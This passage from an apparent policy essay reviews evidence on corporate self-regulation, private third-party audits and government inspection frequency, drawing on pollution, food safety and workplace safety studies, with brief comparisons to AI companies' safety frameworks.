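Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their promises to police themselves, which limits how much a regulator can gain by asking its worst offenders to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

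### When a threat prompts the promise

The odds of a clean inspection rose 3.1-fold at plants that made their promise without an explicit threat of sanctions from regulators, but there was no clear gain at plants that made it after such a threat.

Short's explanation, in an interview with the Stanford Social Innovation Review, is that threats crowd out goodwill. A manager who starts auditing because it seems right will look hard for problems. Once the regulator threatens punishment, the same manager may treat the audit as part of a "cat-and-mouse game" and do only enough to satisfy the regulator. James Salzman, a law professor who once managed environmental affairs for the manufacturer S.C. Johnson in Europe, said audits need strong support from senior managers, who give it more readily when the idea is their own.

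But a company that promises to audit itself only when threatened is probably less committed than one that volunteers, and it might have audited just as badly if the EPA had invited it instead. To find out whether threats destroy goodwill or only bring in reluctant firms, a regulator would have to choose at random which plants to threaten and which to invite. Regulators should make fewer threats if they destroy goodwill. If threats only bring in reluctant firms, they do no harm, but regulators should not expect much from the audits that follow. Short argues that regulators gain little from requiring self-audits in legal settlements, which would be true under either explanation.

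Regulators could follow Short's advice to watch firms more than warn them and still need penalties. An inspector who visits a plant under the Clean Air Act can start a process that ends in a fine, so close surveillance is also a threat, though a less explicit one than a warning. At the American paper mills, fines deterred violations across a whole state, while formal warnings had no detectable effect. Salzman also accepts that "big sticks lead to better compliance".

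### A code of conduct without outside checks

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's response to the Bhopal disaster, had no outside checks for many years. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, created the programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, for tasks such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But they set their own targets, much as AI companies do in their safety frameworks, and graded their own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive.

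King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members called the approach "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care using the emissions reports that American factories file with the EPA. They covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted emissions by toxicity, and compared each plant with similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than comparable companies, and they improved no faster after joining. After 1990 the rest of the industry cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace.

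In the simpler analyses, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The difference was not significant when the researchers compared each firm only with its own record. That stricter test depends on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did, since membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

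The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members' own figures also showed a large improvement, which someone looking only at those figures could easily have credited to Responsible Care.

King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection. Outsiders could not easily tell which members were following the codes, so a careless company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. After an accident, it could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. The researchers also note that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more fully than other companies.

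Results were less favourable in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), which followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing nearly four years of that decline.

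Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, so the study used instrumental variables. This method needs a factor that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on how much its plants pollute. One factor it used was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since those companies were enrolled almost automatically. But companies that join trade associations may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution.

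The nuclear industry's experience suggests that a trade body can do better when a regulator backs it. Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to police themselves, had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Twice, the institute passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear companies, and they competed less with one another, so the regulator may not explain all of the difference.

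### What outside audits added

Responsible Care has since added outside audits, which should show whether the lack of checking was the problem. By 2002, the industry was already responding to King and Lenox's findings by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that certification began in 2005, that every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007, and that companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

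The audits seem to have made little difference. In the final version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). As with Short and Toffel's result for less inspected plants, these results do not rule out a modest benefit.

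One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a management system that set environmental goals and tracked progress towards them, but the programme set no limit on emissions. A company could therefore earn a certificate while polluting heavily. Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them.

Another reason is that by the time the auditors arrived, the law required non-members to do most of the same things as members, and government inspectors could check whether they did. Government rules covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite.

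The trade group, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, this fall is no better evidence that the programme works than the much larger fall in the 1990s.

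### Plans required by law

During the 1990s, 14 American states required plants that handled toxic chemicals to adopt a similar process. Each plant had to review how it made its products and draw up goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not specify the goals or how to reach them.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in these states with those elsewhere. Plants under the planning laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for example by switching to a less toxic solvent, instead of treating the waste afterwards.

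These plants had not volunteered, so an internal process can work even when it is compulsory. Planning may have worked better than Responsible Care partly because it covered every plant above a certain size or level of chemical use, so careless companies had less to gain from appearing to take part. Planning also made managers study their own production lines, and some probably found waste that was costing them money.

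If so, the benefit should shrink over time even at plants that keep planning carefully. Staff would find problems such as a leaking valve or an unnecessary solvent in the first review, leaving less to find in later ones. The slowdown would look like neglect, even though the plant was keeping its earlier gains.

Bennear's results depend on the plants' own reports of their releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of the same kind of state programme, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects nobody to check may find it easier to under-report its pollution than to reduce it.

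In the late 1990s, the USDA began requiring meat and poultry plants to have hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) plans, and it paired the requirement with its own tests for *Salmonella*. It had found the bacterium on about 20 percent of chicken carcasses before the rule, and by 2000 the figure was about 9 percent.

In December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not close a beef-grinding plant only for failing these tests. Chicken plants kept their hazard plans and inspectors still came every day, but failing a test now carried less risk for the company. By 2005 the share of chicken samples with *Salmonella* had risen back to about 16 percent. It then fell to about 7 percent in 2008, as the department concentrated on plants with poor results and began to publish their names.

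This pattern suggests that a hazard plan works less well when failure has no consequences, even if an inspector is in the building. But *Salmonella* in ground beef, the product at issue in the court case, kept falling after the ruling. Beef companies had another strong reason to be careful, because the law banned the sale of ground beef containing a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and many measures that control one bacterium also control the other. The department's samples were not designed to represent all the chicken on sale, so part of the rise and fall could reflect which plants it tested.

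### How routines drift

The expected-penalty model describes managers who decide to cut back on safety, but standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. For example, a worker who has to rinse a mixing tank three times between batches of medicine might rinse it twice one busy afternoon without anything going wrong. After a few months, two rinses could become normal and a new colleague could learn the job that way, even though the written procedure still requires three.

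Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, used FDA inspection results over time to look for this kind of drift in drug factories around the world. They found that plants' adherence to their quality routines commonly decayed between inspections and that an FDA visit halted the decay. Siemsen's school, the Carlson School of Management, said the inspections renewed attention to the routines, but the gains tended to fall off again afterwards. Anand told the University of Illinois News Bureau that this is why factories need "checks and balances".

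Anand and colleagues found signs of decay even though the bias that probably made long gaps look good in Short and Toffel's data would tend to hide it. This makes their finding more convincing.

Drug companies also have strong reasons to care about quality. A contaminated batch can kill patients and bring lawsuits, and an FDA warning letter can do a company serious financial damage. These plants could also expect inspectors to return. If routines decay even under those conditions, the prospect of a visit is not always enough to keep people careful, and inspections are valuable partly because they remind people to follow the routines. Thornton and colleagues thought that news of penalties at other firms serves as a similar reminder.

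Events other than government inspections can also stop decay. Anand and colleagues found that it stopped when another company acquired a plant, perhaps because the new owner looked closely at what it had bought. Mergers appeared to cause decay, possibly because staff had to reconcile two companies' procedures while managers were busy with other things. A firm might get some of the benefit of an inspection by sending people from head office to take a fresh look at each plant.

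How well an internal safety programme works without outside checks depends on whether senior managers listen to their safety staff. Safety staff produce nothing the company can sell, and when money is tight they may lose arguments they used to win. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed and injured many workers. Federal investigators blamed cost-cutting, a failure to invest and pressure for production from BP's executives. In a survey of Transocean's crew on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig the company owned, a few weeks before the 2010 oil spill, about 46 percent thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Both companies had safety procedures, but staff on site had lost the influence or the confidence to insist on them.

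Regulators oversaw both sites, so the disasters are not evidence of what happens when inspections end, but they do suggest how internal safety processes could weaken. Without inspections, a safety manager can no longer warn the board that an inspector may arrive next month, and so loses one argument for keeping those processes up.

### Programmes that lasted

Responsible Care may have prevented accidents even though it failed to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counted chemical-plant accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital between 1988 and 2001, when the programme had no outside auditors. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

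They argue that preventing accidents was in the companies' own interest. An explosion destroys equipment, raises insurance costs and exposes the company to lawsuits, and workers have an obvious reason to cooperate with measures that protect them. Much of the improvement can come from closer attention from managers, which costs little. Cutting toxic emissions usually requires expensive new equipment and benefits the company much less, because most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Responsible Care helped reduce accidents by making chief executives sign the annual safety reports and answer questions from their peers at regional meetings.

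The size of the effect is doubtful. Member plants had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The researchers' estimate of a 69 percent reduction rests on the assumption that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. The data contained only 304 accidents, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they still found a worthwhile reduction, estimated at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

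Processes also seem to last longer where the staff already value them. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 chemical facilities, which found that Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had an environmental programme. These firms had people who understood the codes and could exchange ideas with their counterparts at other firms. The drug factories varied greatly in how fast their routines decayed, although they all answered to the same regulator, so something inside the plants must have mattered. Short and Toffel found that volunteers improved and plants under threat did not, which is also consistent with this.

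This makes it hard for outsiders to predict which firms would keep their standards up. A company whose engineers believe in its audits may publish the same policy as one that keeps an audit manual for show, and King and Lenox warn that in many industries outsiders have no data to tell them apart. The companies in these studies were also subject to government regulation throughout. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, whose evidence is the most favourable to self-regulation, recommend it as a complement to government regulation.

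## When private auditors can stand in for government inspectors

Governments that can't afford enough inspectors sometimes rely on third-party auditors, private bodies that check a firm and report what they find. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose a customer. This might be one reason outside audits added so little to Responsible Care, but nobody re-measured what those auditors had checked. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, and then repeated the auditors' measurements.

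### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year for about a day, samples the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

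These safeguards did not work well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying only about 24,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system. A lottery matched each of these plants with an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, visited unannounced to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the most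 accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system. The approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the paper's estimates, were:

| System | According to the auditor | According to the re-check | Gap |
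|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central fund, re-checks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old system, auditors seem to have made up many of their numbers. For particles in chimney smoke, 73 percent of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of the re-checks were. Some re-checks were much lower than the auditor's figure, so auditors seem to have invented readings even for clean plants.

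Advance notice doesn't explain why the gap between auditors' readings and surprise re-checks was so much smaller under the new system, because plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming. Some plants may have run their pollution controls only for the visit, and even an honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than a re-check.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

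### Whether honest reports reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. A drop of that size in organic waste, one of the water pollutants, would be about 60 milligrams per litre. The plants averaged about 190 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30.

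A plant can make a cut that large and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants also risked the most from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 percent of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

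The pollution result is less certain than the honesty result. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction in pollution fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including the plants' past violations, but the true effect could still be quite small.

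The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But the bonus for accuracy and the re-checks may both have helped. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised re-checks could happen there too.

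Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could profit from a reputation for leniency, even with some re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

The regulator approved a similar system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random. It is harder to know whether the benefits last, because the experiment ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

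### A peanut plant rated "superior"

Audits went wrong in other ways at two American food companies. In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* in products from the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made at least 691 people ill. Kellogg, a PCA customer, required audits of its suppliers. PCA paid for its own audits, and the auditor rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in both 2007 and 2008, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Kellogg Scrutinizes Food Suppliers Due to Peanut Recall*.

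The House of Representatives investigated and published some of the correspondence. In December 2008 the auditor, who worked for the audit company AIB, e-mailed the plant's manager to announce a visit: "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor." Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, said in a statement published by SooToday that audits had completely different results when PCA was not paying for them. *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reported that Nestlé had sent its own auditors to PCA in 2002 and 2006 and rejected it as a supplier.

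Nestlé would have had to recall its own products if the peanuts were contaminated, so its auditors had good reason to be strict. But they visited in different years from the auditors PCA paid and may have used a different standard, so the difference in results does not prove that PCA's payment led to the good rating.

The auditor's task was also limited. According to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, the audit was a standard check of manufacturing practices and cost about $1,000, while AIB's most thorough audit cost $20,000 to $30,000. Kellogg told Perishable Pundit, a food industry newsletter, that it would still have expected the auditor to review the plant's own tests for bacteria.

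Those tests had found *Salmonella* 12 times since 2007, and PCA had released some of the products after an outside laboratory reported negative results, according to Pink Sheet (2009). A negative retest is weak evidence that a batch is safe, because the bacteria are often spread unevenly through it. PCA also gave Kellogg written results that showed no *Salmonella* in the peanut paste it had supplied. In 2014 a federal jury convicted PCA's owner, Stewart Parnell, of fraud and of shipping contaminated food. Even an honest auditor may miss the danger when relying on documents from a dishonest company.

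### A melon farm that scored 96 percent

In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a *Listeria* outbreak that killed at least 30 people. A private auditor had spent about four hours at the farm's packing plant that July and given it a score of 96 percent and a "superior" rating. The farm had chosen Primus Labs from a retailer's list of about ten audit companies, and Primus had subcontracted the job. These details come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012).

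The auditor noticed one of the probable causes of the outbreak. The farm had stopped adding a disinfectant such as chlorine to the water it used to wash melons, and the auditor wrote this on the front page of the report. The farm lost no points for it, because Primus told its auditors to deduct points only for breaking FDA regulations, and disinfecting the water was only recommended in FDA guidance. The subcontractor's president told investigators that "guidelines are opinions" and "regulations are law".

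The president also had a conflict of interest. He had audited the farm in 2010 and had previously worked for it as a consultant. The farm's owners said he had also suggested replacing its cooling equipment. They bought a machine that had been used for potatoes, and FDA officials later named it as another probable cause.

However, a randomly assigned auditor who followed the same scoring rules would probably have given the farm a similar score in 2011. The Gujarat reforms make auditors more likely to report truthfully, but they don't help if the scoring rules measure the wrong things.

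When the FDA visited unannounced in September, 13 of its 39 samples contained *Listeria*. Comparing this result with the audit is unfair because the FDA already suspected the farm and came weeks later. But the auditor took no samples, and so had little chance of finding bacteria. Primus told the committee that buyers would now require auditors to take swabs.

Investigators looked closely at these audits because people had died, so the two cases don't show how often private audits fail. Primus's overall results are more informative. It did about 15,000 audits a year, and about 98 percent of the firms passed. Suppose 5 in every 100 plants are dangerous and 2 in every 100 fail. Even if both failing plants are dangerous, so are 3 of the 98 that pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a plant is dangerous from 5 percent to about 3 percent at best.

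Audits can improve safety even when the pass rate is high, because firms may fix their problems before the auditor arrives. The scores still do little to help a customer tell one supplier from another.

### Safety certificates and selection

Certificates for workplace safety have a somewhat better record. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard that required firms to have certain safety processes but set no maximum injury rate. Firms normally chose and paid the body that certified them. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American injury data. They found that firms with fewer injuries were more likely to seek a certificate. After matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing the changes in each group, they estimated that certification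 reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent.

Matching can account for differences in past injury rates, but not for everything else that leads a firm to seek a certificate. For example, a new and better safety manager might apply for the certificate and also make changes that would have prevented injuries without it. The sample was also fairly small, at roughly 300 certified workplaces according to BSI, which sells such certificates.

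A larger Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found no such improvement after certification. It compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones. The certified workplaces had a 14 percent lower risk of severe accidents than the others two years before certification, and a 15 percent lower risk three years after it. Either safer workplaces had sought certificates, or workplaces had become safer while preparing for the first audit.

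The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. They counted different injuries, and if firms improve while preparing, the estimated effect depends on which earlier years the researchers use for comparison. Other results are mixed. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues (2019) found only a loose relationship between certification and accident rates at Spanish firms. In Ontario, *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) found about 19 percent fewer injuries, excluding COVID-19 cases, among participating manufacturers, but no apparent reduction in construction, healthcare or small firms.

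Selection matters less to a company choosing a supplier than to a regulator that wants to replace inspections. The company can benefit from knowing that certified firms tend to be safer, even if certification didn't make them safer. The regulator needs certification itself to keep firms safe. If the regulator exempted certified firms from inspection, careless firms would also have a reason to get certified, and the certificate would become a worse guide to which firms are safe.

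### When a private audit is worth relying on

The best evidence that private audits can be reliable comes from Gujarat, where firms controlled neither the choice of auditor nor the fee. Requiring firms to choose from a list of approved auditors is a weaker protection, because auditors on the list can still compete by being lenient. Jensen Farms chose its auditor from such a list. The fee also has to cover the cost of the work. The fees for the cheapest Gujarat audits did not, and $1,000 for a visit to a peanut plant probably did not either.

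Someone also has to check the auditors. In Gujarat, re-measuring one reading in five was enough, partly because auditors did not know which ones would be checked. Re-checks are easiest where a second person can repeat the measurement, for example by sampling the same pipe. An auditor's opinion that managers take safety seriously would be harder to verify.

Auditors need access as much as they need independence. The Gujarat auditors could take their own samples from the plant's final outlet. PCA's auditor needed the company's laboratory results, including the positive ones. A reviewer of an AI company would similarly need to see the tests that went badly.

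Publishing audits is a plausible safeguard, but it is less well tested. The audits in Gujarat became more accurate although they went only to the plant and the regulator, so publication isn't always necessary. Publication might have helped at Jensen Farms, where a customer who read past the score would have learned that the wash water contained no disinfectant. India's national audit rules, introduced in August 2025, assign auditors at random but do not require anyone to publish the reports. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the lack of a publication requirement and objects that a government official's findings override the auditor's when they conflict. That power could help correct dishonest audits, but a dishonest official could also use it to overrule accurate findings.

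Accurate audits also need someone to act on them. Jensen Farms' distributor could not recall a buyer asking a grower with a passing grade to fix a problem. In Gujarat, the regulator had cut off power or water to about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the experiment, so a bad report was a threat. Private auditors there could do much of the measuring, but they could not punish plants. Even this regulator had mostly ignored the old audits because it did not trust them, and plant owners had sued to have them abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

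## How often, how deeply and how unpredictably inspectors need to come

Governments that rely on private auditors still have to decide how much inspecting to do themselves. American agencies inspect at very different rates:

| Sites | How often inspectors come | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces under federal OSHA | About once every 191 years on average | The 1970 law that created OSHA set no minimum rate |
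| Food plants under the FDA | Every five years, or every three if high-risk, but the FDA has missed these targets since 2018 | A 2011 law followed several large outbreaks of food poisoning |
| Underground mines | Four full inspections a year | An explosion killed 78 coal miners in Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968 |
| Meat-processing plants | Every working day | Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants |
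| Nuclear power stations | Inspectors work at the site full-time | After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators expanded a new programme of resident inspectors |

The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, calculated the OSHA figure, which EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reported in 2026. It covers only federal inspectors. The AFL-CIO's figure for 1991 was 84 years.

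Most of the recent decline in OSHA inspections has affected firms that gave the agency no particular reason to visit. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2025, the inspections that OSHA planned itself, mostly in dangerous industries, fell by 44 percent, from 24,773 to 13,962. Inspections prompted by accidents, complaints and referrals hardly changed, going from 16,220 to 16,311. The 2010 figures are from OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration Enforcement*, and the 2025 figures are from its current summary.

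The FDA nearly met its targets in 2018 and 2019, then fell far behind during the pandemic. By 2021 it had missed the deadline at 49 percent of the high-risk plants due for a visit and almost 74 percent of the others, according to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a 2025 report by Congress's audit office. FDA officials said a visit cost about $28,600 on average at a high-risk plant and $14,900 at other plants. Keeping all 75,000 or so plants on schedule would take about 17,300 visits a year, which would cost about $335 million at those prices. The FDA was also late with most of its follow-up visits to plants with significant violations, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025) by HHS OIG, the health department's internal watchdog.

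Mine inspections come much closer to the legal requirement, although the Mine Safety and Health Administration has overstated how close. It reported completing almost every required inspection. Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2023), an audit by that department's watchdog, estimated that the agency had missed 1,589 between fiscal years 2018 and 2021, a small number compared with the 78,598 inspections the auditors analysed. In most of the missed cases, an inspector had found the mine idle, and the agency had counted the trip in place of an inspection.

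Inspections are generally more frequent where the danger is greater. Methane can build up in a coal mine within hours, and one explosion can kill dozens of people. But Congress and regulators set most of these inspection rates after a disaster or a scandal, and nobody seems to have tested whether three mine inspections a year would work as well as four. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how much inspection is enough.

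### Why the number of visits is not enough

The expected-penalty model, in its simple form, assumes that an inspector who comes will find any violation. To relax this, let m be the number of visits a year, d the chance that a visit uncovers the violation, and f the penalty each time. A firm that neglects safety all year then expects to pay about

m·d·f.

Neglect pays if it saves the firm more than this. Suppose that it saves $20,000 a year and that each discovery costs the firm $50,000. The number of visits needed to make neglect unprofitable depends heavily on d:

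| Visit | Chance of finding the violation | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough and unannounced | 80% | One every two years |
| Hurried and unannounced | 30% | Four every three years |
| Announced a week ahead | 2% | Twenty a year |

These figures are invented, but 30 percent is within the range that Mendeloff's panel of OSHA inspectors estimated for most violations. The effect of advance notice depends on how long the hazard takes to fix. A week's warning is enough time to clean a kitchen, but not to replace a ventilation system.

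### More visits to the same restaurants

Public health officials in Hamilton, Ontario, suspected from their own records that extra visits had stopped helping. Between 2001 and 2003, the share of required food inspections they completed rose from 71 to 85 percent, and the share of routine inspections that needed no return visit rose from 43 to 77 percent. By 2005 they were completing 95 percent of required inspections, but the share that needed no return visit had not improved further.

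*Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance* (Newbold, McKeary and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2006 trial that used a lottery to assign high-risk premises, such as full-service restaurants and care home kitchens, to three, four or five routine inspections a year. Inspectors found critical infractions, such as food at an unsafe temperature, at an average rate of 0.16 per visit in premises assigned three inspections, 0.19 in those assigned four and 0.21 in those assigned five. The differences were not statistically significant.

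Given the trial's results, the extra visits are unlikely to have a large benefit, but they could have a small one. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that the true infraction rate with five visits could be anywhere from 9 percent lower to 74 percent higher than with three. This range is too narrow, because the calculation treats infractions at the same restaurant as unrelated.

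The groups were also no longer fully random by the end of the year. The health department had assigned 110 premises to five visits, but only 56 were still in that group. Some had closed, and Newbold and colleagues moved premises that had received fewer visits than planned into a lower group. If inspectors were more likely to make the fifth visit where they were worried, the five-visit group would look worse than it should. Newbold and colleagues also compared premises by the average time between visits and again found no significant trend, but inspectors' choices could have affected that comparison too.

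Another limitation is that the department did not tell restaurants about the change, and inspectors said most operators didn't notice it. The trial therefore shows the effect of a fourth or fifth visit itself, but not the effect of expecting more visits, which is the main reason frequency matters in the standard model.

Other studies of restaurants have had mixed results. Newbold and colleagues cite a larger randomised study in Ottawa-Carleton, published in 1984, that also found no benefit from more frequent inspections. But Allwood, Lee and Borden-Glass found in *The vital role of restaurant health inspections* that scores fell significantly at restaurants whose inspections were cut from four in 1987 to three or two in 1988. Violations of food temperature rules also rose at restaurants with fewer visits. All the groups they describe had fewer inspections in 1988, so a hot summer or stricter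 marking that year could have produced the same result.

The decline may start only after a much longer gap. For *The effects of inspection frequency and food handler education* (1995), three senior inspectors visited randomly selected restaurants in three Canadian provinces. Restaurants scored worse if their last inspection was more than 12 months earlier, but shorter gaps made no difference. Together, the Canadian studies suggest that going from no visits to one a year helps a restaurant much more than going from three to five.

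### Why extra random visits did little in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested more frequent inspections in the same Indian state as the audit experiment. The sample covered 960 industrial plants (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator doubled the inspection rate at some of them and had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

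Unlike the restaurants in Hamilton, these plants noticed the change. According to a summary in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024), they reported more scrutiny and received more citations, but their average emissions did not fall. So a lack of awareness does not explain the weak result.

A better explanation is that most of the extra visits went to plants with little to fear from them, since the regulator was much more likely to threaten extreme polluters with closure. Suppose that a visit leads to such a threat 5 percent of the time at an ordinary violator and 70 percent of the time at an extreme one, and that one plant in ten is extreme. Ten random visits would then produce

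9 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 threats.

Ten visits to extreme polluters would produce seven.

The regulator already aimed its visits at the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better measurement would have made its choices more effective.

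The threefold difference comes from a model of how plants weigh penalties against the cost of controls, so it is less certain than the experiment's finding that the extra visits achieved little. Random visits are still useful, because a regulator that returns only to known offenders is unlikely to discover new ones. OSHA's lotteries did reduce injuries, probably because OSHA drew the names from a list of dangerous workplaces and most visits ended in a fine.

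### Choosing whom to visit

Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces where inspections would help most. They identified those workplaces by using machine learning on results from OSHA's lotteries. Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have worked almost as well.

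That estimate uses records from firms that did not know about the new rule. If OSHA adopted the rule, some firms might report fewer injuries to avoid a visit, which would make the predictions less accurate.

Ko and colleagues argued that OSHA should instead favour plants it had never visited over those it had, because violations fell so much between the first and second inspections. This can conflict with a policy of returning to past offenders, but OSHA could do both by starting with dangerous workplaces that no inspector has seen, then returning to those with the worst inspection results.

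Restaurant inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona, suggest how a regulator could find time for those return visits. When the county switched to a weaker form of inspection, some establishments kept their perfect records, while others that had serious violations got worse. Makofske therefore proposed taking one visit from a lower-risk establishment with two clean inspections in a row and giving it to a higher-risk one with a very bad result. In 2018 the sample included 2,785 lower-risk establishments with clean records and 2,510 very bad results at higher-risk ones, so there would have been enough visits to reassign.

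Nobody has tried this rule in the county. An establishment that kept its kitchen clean for a year or two under weaker inspections might become careless if it expected permanently fewer visits. The rule could also deter violations before any extra visit, since managers would know that a bad result meant more inspections.

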